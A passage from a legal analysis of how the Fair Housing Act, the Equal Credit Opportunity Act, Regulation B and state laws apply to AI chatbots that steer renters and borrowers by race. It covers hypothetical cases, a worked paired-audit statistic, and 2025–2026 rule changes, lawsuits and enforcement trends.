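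In 2019 HUD proposed a narrower rule with special defenses for algorithms. One would have protected a company that used a recognized outside firm's model as intended. That defense might have helped the landlord in case C if someone had challenged the chatbot's effects, but HUD dropped it from the final 2020 rule, which still made claims harder to bring. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the 2020 rule before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. Another federal court upheld the reinstated rule that September, and the challengers appealed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026).

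On January 14, 2026, after a presidential order against disparate impact liability, HUD (2026) proposed to rescind its rule on such liability. It argued that the rule no longer reflects current case law and that, since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts do not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD did not argue that the FHA rules out disparate impact claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that the proposal would leave the standards entirely to the courts.

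The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) added a plan to remove similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. Renee Williams (2026) noted in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*, written for the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), that the August notice made no further changes to the FHA part. Comments closed on October 9. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the 2023 rule has not been repealed.

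Deleting HUD's rule would not overturn Inclusive Communities, which interprets the statute itself. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can undo that decision, though three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court. But plaintiffs would lose settled rules about who must prove what. In Inclusive Communities, the trial judge had made Texas prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and the appeals court reversed him because HUD's new rule put that burden on the plaintiff. Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to decide when claims are viable without guidance from HUD. State law may matter more as a result. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance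 (NFHA, 2026).

### A worked example

Suppose a fair housing group writes 100 requests for neighborhood recommendations in Chicago, each with a different budget and commute. It sends every request to an AI assistant twice, once as a user who mentions being Black and once as a user who mentions being white. The assistant recommends mostly Black areas to 46 of the Black users and 20 of the white users, a gap of 26 percentage points.

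To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the group compares it with the variation it would expect if race made no difference. Overall, 66 of the 200 profiles, or 33%, were sent to mostly Black areas. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck:

$$z=\frac{0.46-0.20}{\sqrt{0.33\times0.67\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}=\frac{0.26}{0.0665}\approx 3.9$$

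If race made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about once in 11,000 such tests. Because the requests come in pairs, a statistician might instead count only the pairs in which the two answers differed, which gives a z-score between 3.2 and 5.1, depending on how the 46 and the 20 overlap. In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors in Texas, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. The group's result exceeds that threshold, although its estimate of the gap is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 39 points.

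If a chatbot gives different guidance when only the stated race changes, that is good evidence of disparate treatment. To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff would also need to identify a neutral policy and provide evidence of its effect on actual users.

Among other objections, the company would question whether the gap is repeatable. One hundred different requests are better than ten requests sent ten times each, because two or three odd wordings could produce most of the gap in the set of ten. A second run on new requests would help settle this.

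It would also ask how the group chose Chicago, because luck becomes a better explanation if the group tried many cities and reported only the worst. Samad and colleagues made 84 comparisons at each level of detail. Even among that many, the chance that luck alone would produce a result this extreme is below 1%, so luck is still a poor explanation here, though the result applies only to Chicago.

It may be harder for the renter to get the evidence she needs about the model version that answered her, with the same instructions and features, because the company may have replaced it by the time she sues. The group's testers also differ from real users, who may never state their race and who ask follow-up questions. Logs of real conversations would show how often race comes up.

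The example also bears on individual renters' claims. If Black users had received mostly Black lists at the same rate as white users, 20 of them would have received such lists instead of 46. Race therefore made the difference for at least 26 of the 46, or 57%. A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so a renter picked at random from the 46 would barely meet that standard on these numbers alone, but sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

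### Causation and damages

Proving that race changed the list would not by itself prove that the list caused her a loss. The main precedent on the link between discrimination and loss is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of America Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017), which the Second Circuit followed in ruling for CoreLogic. Miami accused two banks of making predatory loans to Black and Latino residents. It argued that the loans led to foreclosures, which lowered property values, reduced tax revenue and raised the city's costs. The Court accepted that a city could sue over such losses but required "some direct relation" between the injury and the banks' conduct, as quoted in Justia's *Bank of America Corp. v. Miami* (2017).

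The Court left lower courts to work out how direct the relation must be, according to NLIHC's *Supreme Court Decides Cities Have Standing Fair Housing Cases*. Miami dropped its suits in 2020 before getting a final answer. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim by Oakland in *City of Oakland v. Wells Fargo & Company* because the link between the bank's lending and the city's losses was too indirect. A city that blamed a chatbot for deepening segregation and shrinking its tax base would probably lose for the same reason.

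A user is much closer to the harm. The company would argue that her own choice, made after reading the chatbot's answer, broke the chain of causation. If courts accepted that argument, few steering claims could succeed, because steering works by influencing what people choose. The company has a better argument if she ignored the list of neighborhoods or had already settled on one. Her chat history, searches and apartment tours would show whether she relied on the answer, and she would have to hand them over even if they hurt her case.

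The FHA lets courts award punitive damages and actual damages, including compensation for emotional distress. In case C, the mother's financial loss is fairly easy to calculate. If she rented a comparable apartment for $200 a month more, she lost $2,400 over a one-year lease, plus the cost of a longer search. The user in case B would first have to identify an apartment she would have rented if it had appeared near the top of her list. In case E, a family that gave up after reading the advertisement has a direct claim against the landlord and a less direct one against the assistant's owner.

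The renter in case A may have the hardest time putting a dollar amount on her loss. The neighborhoods on her list may have had cheaper apartments but worse schools or fewer jobs nearby, and she can't easily prove what her life would have been like elsewhere. She could claim distress at learning that the assistant had treated her differently, or ask mainly for a court order requiring changes to the assistant.

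The borrower in case D could have the largest loss. On a $300,000 loan, an interest rate of 7.5% instead of 6.5% costs about $201 more a month, or roughly $72,500 over 30 years. To recover that sum, he would have to show that he took the more expensive loan because of the advice and that an ordinary bank would have approved him at the lower rate. The second is difficult to show because he never applied to an ordinary bank. He could compare himself with the user in the mostly white area. If a bank approved her with the same income, debts and credit score, it would probably have approved him too.

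## Lending advice and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

In case D, a general assistant advised a borrower not to apply for a standard mortgage. He has to rely mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits a "creditor" from discriminating against an "applicant". Neither term clearly applies here, because the company that provides the assistant makes no loans and the borrower never applied for one.

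### Who counts as a creditor

ECOA covers anyone who regularly extends credit or regularly arranges for others to extend it. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Section 1002.2(l), as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines a creditor as a person who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. The mortgage lender Newrez meets that definition, but OpenAI does not.

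For the bans on discrimination in section 1002.4(a) and discouragement in section 1002.4(b), a creditor is also someone who regularly refers people to creditors, or who "selects or offers to select creditors" for them. The official commentary gives real estate brokers, car dealers and home builders as examples. A car dealer doesn't decide who gets a loan, but one who sends Black customers to an expensive finance company can do as much harm as a lender who overcharges them.

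The Federal Reserve's parallel regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), uses the same definition. The definition's main limit is that a business is not responsible for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before getting involved in the transaction. This protects a company that refers a borrower in good faith to a lender that then discriminates, but not a company whose own choice of lender depended on the borrower's race.

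Whether the company that owns the assistant is a creditor depends on what the assistant did. If it gave only general advice, telling the borrower to hold off on a standard mortgage without naming any lender, it did not refer him to a lender or select one for him. The company would then probably fall outside ECOA altogether.

In case D, the assistant also named several lenders that charge more. This fits the words "selects or offers to select" well, and the definition requires neither a fee nor a forwarded application. The company behind a widely used assistant would struggle to deny that it names lenders regularly. It would argue instead that it only provided information, like a newspaper column comparing mortgage rates, and that the user did the selecting. Unlike a newspaper column, however, the assistant tailored its list to this borrower using his bank records and address. The borrower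 has a plausible argument, but courts have not settled whether this wording covers a chatbot.

In the third case, the assistant passes him to a lender and the company collects a fee. The company would then be regularly referring prospective applicants to creditors, which fits the definition. This is already LendingTree's business, and OpenAI's idea of letting users apply for a credit card inside ChatGPT would bring it much closer to the same position. If the assistant also screened people out under criteria agreed with the lender, the company might be participating in the credit decision, in which case all of Regulation B would apply.

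### Discouraging people who have not applied

Even if the company is a creditor, the borrower is not an applicant in the ordinary sense. Regulation B has addressed this problem since 1975 by prohibiting statements that discourage prospective applicants. Otherwise, a lender could avoid the Act by turning people away before they applied. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that narrowed this prohibition, gives the example of a sign offering credit only to applicants under 65.

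The main precedent is CFPB v. Townstone Financial. Townstone, a small Chicago mortgage lender, advertised through a radio show and podcast. Its hosts talked about crime on the city's South Side and called one grocery store "Jungle Jewel". The CFPB sued in 2020, alleging that such remarks would discourage Black listeners from applying for loans. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2023 because ECOA mentions only applicants.

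In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reversed that decision. It held that the ban on discouraging prospective applicants was consistent with the Act's text. Congress had authorized regulations to prevent evasion of the Act, and in 1991 it had told agencies to report creditors to the Justice Department for repeatedly discouraging or denying applications.

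Townstone settled that November for $105,000. In March 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, joined Townstone in asking the trial judge to cancel the settlement and return the money. The judge refused in June, citing the importance of finality in judgments. The appeals court's ruling also remains in force.

That ruling may not help the borrower sue on his own, because Townstone was a government case. ECOA makes a creditor liable to an "aggrieved applicant", so a company could argue that someone who never applied can't claim damages. He might need a public agency to act for him.

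Townstone's statements also differ from the assistant's advice because everyone who listened to the show heard the same remarks, and the CFPB could quote them. The borrower's complaint depends on comparing the advice he received with an answer he never saw.

### What changed in July 2026

On November 13, 2025, after presidential orders against disparate impact liability, the CFPB proposed rewriting these rules. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the changes as proposed. GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists the final rule's publication date as April 22, 2026, and its effective date as July 21. The CFPB says the discouragement changes do not affect statements made before the effective date, so the older wording would still govern a conversation from June.

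| Subject | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Regulation B said Congress intended an "effects test" | It says the Act provides no such test |
| Form of discouragement | The commentary included acts and practices | Only words and images count |
| Test for discouragement | Would the statement discourage a reasonable person from applying, on a prohibited basis? | Should the creditor know that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a denial or worse terms because of a protected characteristic? |
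| Encouraging one group | Could count as discouraging those left out | Cannot discourage people outside the intended audience |
| Special purpose credit programs | For-profit lenders could, under certain conditions, reserve programs for people of a particular race or sex | They may not use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility |

The borrower in case D would have difficulty meeting the new discouragement test. The assistant told him not to apply, but he would probably have assumed this was because of his finances. Nothing in the answer would make a reasonable person expect a bank to reject him because of his race. His best evidence is that the assistant encouraged a similar user in a mostly white area, but under the new commentary, encouraging one group can't count as discouraging another. The test also refers to what "the creditor" would do with an application. The assistant's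 owner might be a creditor under the wider definition, but it has no power to approve or deny a loan.

A chatbot's reply is riskier when it explicitly responds to something the user has said. The CFPB kept an older example of prohibited discouragement, in which a creditor tells an applicant not to bother applying after he says he is retired. A chatbot could easily write the same thing. The lender might argue that it could not have known what its model would write to one person. That argument would be reasonable for a strange, isolated reply, but weak if tests or complaints had already revealed the problem.

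The commentary now also lists statements that are not discouragement, including support for local police and advice to look into a neighborhood's schools, grocery stores and crime statistics. Some commenters objected that these examples closely resemble what Townstone's hosts had said. The CFPB replied that it was using the same authority the Seventh Circuit had recognized. The court had upheld the agency's power to ban discouragement but had not required it to keep the ban as broad as before.

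A small deletion from Regulation B could affect how lenders test their chatbots. The regulation lets a lender withhold certain self-tests, such as paired tests, from agencies and applicants if it corrects the likely violations it finds. The old text explicitly said that lenders could also withhold these tests from prospective applicants. The CFPB removed those words and said it intended no change in substance, but state attorneys general warned that lenders might now test less. If they are right, the deletion would discourage the tests that could reveal a problem like the one in case D.

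### The dispute over effects

Losing disparate impact claims may hurt the borrower more than the new discouragement test does, because the assistant never received his race. The new commentary covers a neutral criterion, such as his address, only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting a protected group. A developer whose model learned to associate certain addresses with expensive lenders may not have intended to do either.

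Many commenters told the CFPB that claims based on discriminatory effects matter most for AI, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB replied that such claims could burden AI developers and make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit. It also argued that Congress had already decided whether to allow such claims when it wrote the Act.

That last argument depends on comparing ECOA with the FHA. ECOA has no equivalent of the FHA's "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court relied on in Inclusive Communities. ECOA only forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The CFPB reads that phrase as covering a creditor's reasons for acting but not the results.

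Opponents point out that in the same decision, the Court also accepted effects claims under the FHA's section on home loans, whose wording is much closer to ECOA's. The CFPB answers that the FHA section has an exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless without effects claims, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report saying that courts were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives priority to the text.

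Two federal appeals courts have accepted effects claims under ECOA with little discussion of its wording, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Under Loper Bright, a judge could allow an effects claim despite the new rule, but the CFPB's distinction between ECOA and the FHA is plausible enough that a plaintiff would take a considerable risk by relying on one.

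Companies may also have a defense if a court later invalidates the rule, because ECOA protects creditors that acted in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule. A company could argue that this protection covers practices it adopted after July 21, 2026. A plaintiff would answer that the rule only stopped prohibiting those practices, and that doing something a rule doesn't mention isn't conforming to it.

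Two groups of plaintiffs are asking courts to strike the rule down. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first suit in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and did not properly justify the change. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also dispute the appointment of the agency's acting director, a challenge that could invalidate the rule without a decision on disparate impact.

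The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second suit in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have blocked the rule yet. The CFPB wrote the rule so that if a court strikes down one part, the others can remain in effect, so a court could restore the effects test and leave the narrower discouragement test in place.

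Special purpose credit programs extend credit to groups that would otherwise have trouble getting it. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule's restrictions practically eliminate the programs that for-profit lenders offer to historically underserved groups. A chatbot that relies on older web pages may keep recommending such programs after lenders have closed them.

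### Why mortgages are different

The CFPB's rule interprets ECOA, not the FHA. If Newrez's assistant gave worse guidance to people from mostly Black areas, a plaintiff could still try to prove disparate impact under the FHA, regardless of Regulation B. For a car loan or credit card, the plaintiff would usually have to rely on ECOA or state law.

This distinction barely helps the borrower in case D, even though he wants a mortgage. The FHA's section on home loans probably doesn't cover a general assistant, and Regulation B, which may cover it, no longer allows claims based on discriminatory effects. He would have a stronger claim if the assistant's owner also brokered mortgages, because the FHA section would then apply.

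State law could fill part of the gap. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. A race-neutral change, such as hiding every borrower's address from the chatbot, would reduce that risk.

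### When a chatbot turns someone down

When a creditor rejects an application, ECOA entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. The creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and a rejection notice must either include the reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

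The CFPB has applied this duty to AI in two circulars, which are guidance rather than regulations. In 2022 it wrote that a creditor can't excuse a missing or vague explanation by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a creditor can't choose the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if that wasn't the real reason. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit because of where she shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

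The circulars' current status is uncertain. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that it rescinded its guidance on special purpose credit programs the following June. Without the circulars, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because ECOA and Regulation B require them and the 2026 rule did not change that requirement. However, lenders would lose a clear official statement that using complex software does not excuse them from it.

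The duty begins with an application, and a conversation can become one without any form. The CFPB's official commentary defines a creditor's application procedures partly by the creditor's actual practices. Whether a question about loans counts as an application depends on how the lender responds, not on what the person asked for. If the lender evaluates the person's information, decides to decline, and says so, it has treated the question as an application.

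Suppose a borrower tells a lender's chatbot her income and credit score and asks about a mortgage. The chatbot describes a general policy if it explains that the lender requires a score of at least 620, but if it replies that she doesn't qualify, the lender may have rejected an application and owe her a notice. The lender could argue that it never authorized the chatbot to make decisions. She would have a good answer if the chatbot applied the lender's underwriting guidelines to her finances and she had no reason to think anyone else would review the result.

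A lender can't safely solve this problem by having the model write the notice. The notice must give the real reasons, and a language model can invent plausible ones, as one did in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. A lender would do better to make the decision with rules or a scoring model whose factors it can identify, and use the chatbot only to communicate the result.

The owner of the assistant in case D does not have to give the borrower an explanation, even if the owner counts as a creditor under the ban on discrimination. The wider definition of "creditor" applies only to the bans on discrimination and discouragement, not to the rules on notices. A bank would have to tell the borrower why it rejected him, but the owner has no such duty if the assistant persuades him never to approach the bank.

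### The Earnest settlement

The clearest example of enforcement against AI in lending is Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations, which agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The state had accused Earnest of failing to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

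Earnest's models helped decide who got a loan and on what terms. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a three-stage process that included "knockout rules", which rejected some applicants early, including those who lacked at least a green card. The state also objected to a factor based on the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which it said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Like the address in case D, that factor is neutral on its face but closely connected with race.

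The state's allegations went beyond the models' results. According to the National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI-based fair lending violations*, investigators reviewed automated and manual decisions and concluded that Earnest had not overseen its systems properly or assessed them for discriminatory effects. The state also alleged that some denial notices gave inaccurate reasons.

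The settlement required Earnest to set up detailed governance of its models, including fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) notes that the company must also report regularly on its compliance. These duties would suit a lender's chatbot well, since the lender could run the same paired tests on it before release and after each model change.

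The case is a weak legal precedent. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the parties used an assurance of discontinuance, a formal promise that takes the place of a court order. No judge decided whether Earnest's models were unlawful. Massachusetts also relied partly on ECOA when Regulation B still recognized the effects test, so a similar case today would depend more on state law.

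An earlier investigation in New York, by contrast, found no unlawful discrimination. The state's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants after some couples complained in 2019 that the card, which Goldman Sachs issued, gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands. The department's 2021 report did criticize the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, so comparing their limits is much less reliable than a paired test.

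Both investigations concerned companies that plainly made credit decisions. The owner of a general assistant would dispute that it makes such decisions, but the Massachusetts consumer protection law covers unfair and deceptive practices in business generally, so the state could try to use it against the company in case D without first proving that the company was a creditor.

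## Federal, state and private enforcement

A lawsuit today over one of the five answers would probably come from a state attorney general, a private fair housing group or the user. Federal agencies can still enforce the FHA and ECOA, as the Justice Department did against Meta in 2022. But they now bring far fewer cases, and the president has told them to give claims based on discriminatory effects a low priority.

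### Federal priorities

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directs agencies to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on disparate impact. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift orders already won on that theory. An executive order can't amend a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

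The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that disparate impact liability treats unequal outcomes as discrimination even when nobody meant to discriminate. The administration says businesses then have to consider race to balance their results, in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The CFPB made a similar argument about lenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Proposes Gutting Fair Lending Enforcement Standards*.

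Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* points out that the law forbids only unjustified effects and adds that looking at effects can expose disguised intentional discrimination. This dispute matters most in case D, because the renter in case A can claim disparate treatment, which the administration says it still opposes.

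HUD might not pursue a complaint about discriminatory chatbot guidance. In September 2025 it shifted its attention to cases with "the Strongest Evidence of Intentional Discrimination", according to the Structured Finance Association's *HUD Sued by Democratic AGs Over Fair Housing Limitations* (2026). Investigators usually look for a remark or an email that reveals a motive, but a chatbot case is more likely to depend on a statistical comparison of answers.

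HUD is investigating Wells Fargo over programs meant to expand homeownership among households of color. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026) describes a letter in which several states opposed the investigation. Given HUD's investigation, a company that changed its chatbot's answers to favor minority borrowers might attract more federal attention than one whose chatbot discouraged them.

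Federal agencies took a different position in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which said that existing laws apply to automated systems and warned that developers don't always understand how others will use their products. The FHA and ECOA have not changed since then.

### Complaints and cases

People filed 32,321 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *New Fair Housing Trends Report Finds Pervasive Discrimination* (2025). The Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025) shows that private nonprofit groups handled 74% of them, state and local agencies 21%, HUD 5% and the Justice Department 0.14%.

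The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts only 20,805 complaints for 2025. Most of the apparent drop from 2024 reflects missing data. HUD refused to share its figures for the first time since the series began in 1996, and the count also leaves out the state and local agencies that HUD helps fund. Without those agencies, the 2024 total was 24,001, so the comparable fall was about 13%. Fair housing groups also had less capacity to take complaints, so the fall is poor evidence that discrimination declined.

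*No Data, No Funding, No Enforcement* (Uzeta, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed 31 fair housing cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 44 the year before, and that only five of the 31 came after January 2025. Cases alleging a pattern or practice of discrimination, the type best suited to a company whose software answers millions of people, fell from 21 to three. HUD's fair housing office has about a third of the staff it had in January 2025.

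Private groups have had trouble too. *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge blocked a HUD plan that would have defunded more than 100 of them. But Uzeta reports that 62 groups had already had their funding disrupted in 2025, and 15 of them cut back or stopped testing. Less testing will probably leave more steering undetected. Disability accounted for 55% of the complaints counted in 2025, nearly five times as many as race, and a refused wheelchair ramp is much easier to notice than a neighborhood missing from a list.

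### What private plaintiffs can claim

Both statutes let private plaintiffs sue without waiting for an agency, but on different terms.

| | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone whom a discriminatory housing practice has injured or is about to injure | An "aggrieved applicant" |
| Time limit | Two years, not counting time when a HUD complaint is pending | Five years |
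| Compensation | Actual damages | Actual damages |
| Punitive damages | No fixed cap | $10,000 for an individual; for a class, $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less |
| Also available | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders and legal fees |

A person can instead file a free complaint with HUD within one year. The right to recover legal fees matters in case A, where the renter's financial loss may be too small or uncertain to pay for a lawyer. In case D, ECOA does not cap compensation for a more expensive mortgage, but its $500,000 limit on punitive damages in a class action would do little to deter the owner of a widely used assistant.

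Time limits are a problem for people who learn about discrimination from a later audit. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court held that when a discriminatory practice continues, the time limit runs from its last occurrence. The renter in case A could argue that the assistant kept steering people long after it answered her. The company would reply that it has since replaced the model several times and that each version was a separate practice.

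Many users have also agreed not to go to court. OpenAI's terms, for example, have required most American consumers to take disputes to private arbitration and have barred class actions. An arbitrator can award damages, but a renter who must proceed alone and in private may find it harder to prove a pattern of discrimination. These agreements do not bind government agencies that never signed them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in EEOC v. Waffle House (2002). They also do not bind a family that reads the advertisement in case E without ever having used the assistant.

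### Standing for testers and fair housing groups

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In Havens, the Supreme Court held that section 3604(d) gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available homes. Sylvia Coleman, the Black tester who was falsely told there were no vacancies, had therefore suffered an injury even though she didn't want an apartment and may have expected a false answer. The white tester was told the truth, so he could not sue on that basis.

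The testers' organization, Housing Opportunities Made Equal, could also sue because it alleged that Havens's steering had "perceptibly impaired" its counseling and referral services. For decades, fair housing groups relied on that phrase to claim the time and money they spent responding to discrimination.

FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024) made it harder for advocacy organizations to establish standing. Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal rules on the drug mifepristone, and said they had spent money studying it and informing the public. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" this way. It described Havens as an unusual case in which false information had directly interfered with an organization's counseling service, and compared that organization to a retailer whose supplier sells it defective goods.

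Under this narrower reading, a housing counselor has a fairly good claim if clients keep arriving with wrong information from a chatbot, but a group that only tests the chatbot and publishes the results does not. Open Communities settled with Harbor Group and PERQ five months before the 2024 decision. If it sued now, its long investigation of the leasing chatbot would not be enough. It would have a stronger case if it showed how the chatbot's answers had disrupted its work with voucher holders.

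The 2024 decision did not change individual testers' standing to sue, but other rulings have made it less secure. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation is not by itself a concrete injury. In 2023 it agreed to decide in Acheson Hotels v. Laufer whether a woman who checked hotel websites for accessibility information without planning to stay could sue under disability law. It later dismissed the case as moot, and Havens remains binding for now.

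### Is a researcher with a chatbot a tester?

The best claim would come from someone who wrote to a leasing chatbot as a mother of two and was falsely told that a vacant apartment was taken. She would be in nearly the same position as Coleman in Havens. The facts in Samad and colleagues' audit are much less like those in Havens, because a list of zip codes contains no false statement about an available home. HUD's rule against limiting information covers more conduct than section 3604(d), but a federal agency can't lower the constitutional injury requirement.

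The researcher's identity is another difficulty. Coleman was Black, but a researcher may write as a Black renter in one message and a white renter in the next. Section 3604(d) forbids giving false information "to any person because of race" and does not explicitly say whose race, so the researcher can argue that it covers the race of an invented renter. The company would respond that the person it allegedly discriminated against does not exist.

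Automation weakens the claim further. Lo sent the models thousands of requests, and software processed the answers. A court could doubt that anyone was misinformed if the program compared the false answer with the true one before anyone read it. Researchers also often query a model through a developer interface rather than the product renters use. A fair housing group planning a lawsuit would be safer if a few human testers held ordinary conversations on the landlord's website, with a large automated audit as supporting evidence.

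A researcher may also have accepted terms that forbid fake identities or automated use. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge concluded that academics who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a federal computer crime merely by violating the sites' terms. A company could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Researchers without standing to sue can still testify as experts in a renter's case. They can also give their results to a state attorney general, who can enforce state civil rights law without having been injured by the chatbot.

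### What the states can enforce

The attorneys general of Massachusetts, California, New York, Illinois and ten other states issued the September 2026 guidance. It urges businesses to use data collection, training and public engagement to check that their practices are fair. It says it creates no new rights or obligations, so it helps plaintiffs mostly by showing which states are willing to bring cases.

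State law often protects people whom federal law leaves out. Since January 2023, Illinois has barred landlords from rejecting tenants because of a lawful source of income, including housing vouchers. If a leasing chatbot turns away an Illinois renter over a voucher, the renter therefore doesn't have to show that the policy disadvantages Black renters, as Elizabeth Richardson had to in her federal claim. The FHA allows states to add such protections because it overrides only state laws that require or permit housing discrimination.

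HUD tried to discourage states from enforcing these protections. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* reports that HUD threatened in September 2025 to cut off funding for state agencies that enforced source-of-income rules and some other protections. HUD also barred the agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. Illinois and California led a lawsuit in March 2026, arguing that the FHA sets "a floor, not a ceiling" (Orrick, 2026). HUD dropped the conditions in September 2026 and said it did not plan to bring them back, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026). The states then withdrew the suit. The outcome protects the state agencies' funding, but HUD can still choose which cases it investigates itself.

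New Jersey has gone furthest on disparate impact. Its rules, which took effect in December 2025, apply the state's Law Against Discrimination to policies with unjustified discriminatory effects in housing, lending and other areas. Earlier guidance from the state's civil rights division warned that a business can be liable for a discriminatory automated tool even if another company built it. That position would help the mother in case C sue the landlord. The lenders' association AFSA reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois has also moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

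California's Unruh Civil Rights Act would be particularly useful to the renter in case A. It covers "all business establishments", so she would not have to connect the assistant to the sale or rental of a home. It also provides at least $4,000 in damages for each violation, so she would not have to prove how much a worse list of neighborhoods had harmed her. The borrower in case D would find it harder to win because most Unruh claims require intentional discrimination. Testers also have less room to sue under the Act than under Havens. In White v. Square (2019), California's highest court held that a person who meets discriminatory terms on a website can sue if he genuinely intended to use the service.

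States can also enforce through licensing. California's real estate regulator has warned agents and brokers that they are responsible for information AI produces, and it can discipline a license holder even if no injured renter sues. It cannot use this power against a company that offers a general assistant and needs no real estate license.

Colorado's 2024 act was supposed to be the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about housing, loans and other important matters. Even that version largely exempted chatbots that only answer questions and make recommendations, provided their terms of use prohibited discriminatory content, so it might not have covered the assistants in cases A and D.

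The act never had its intended effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A renter can learn from a notice that software is involved, but not that someone of another race received a different list.

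### Federal limits on state law

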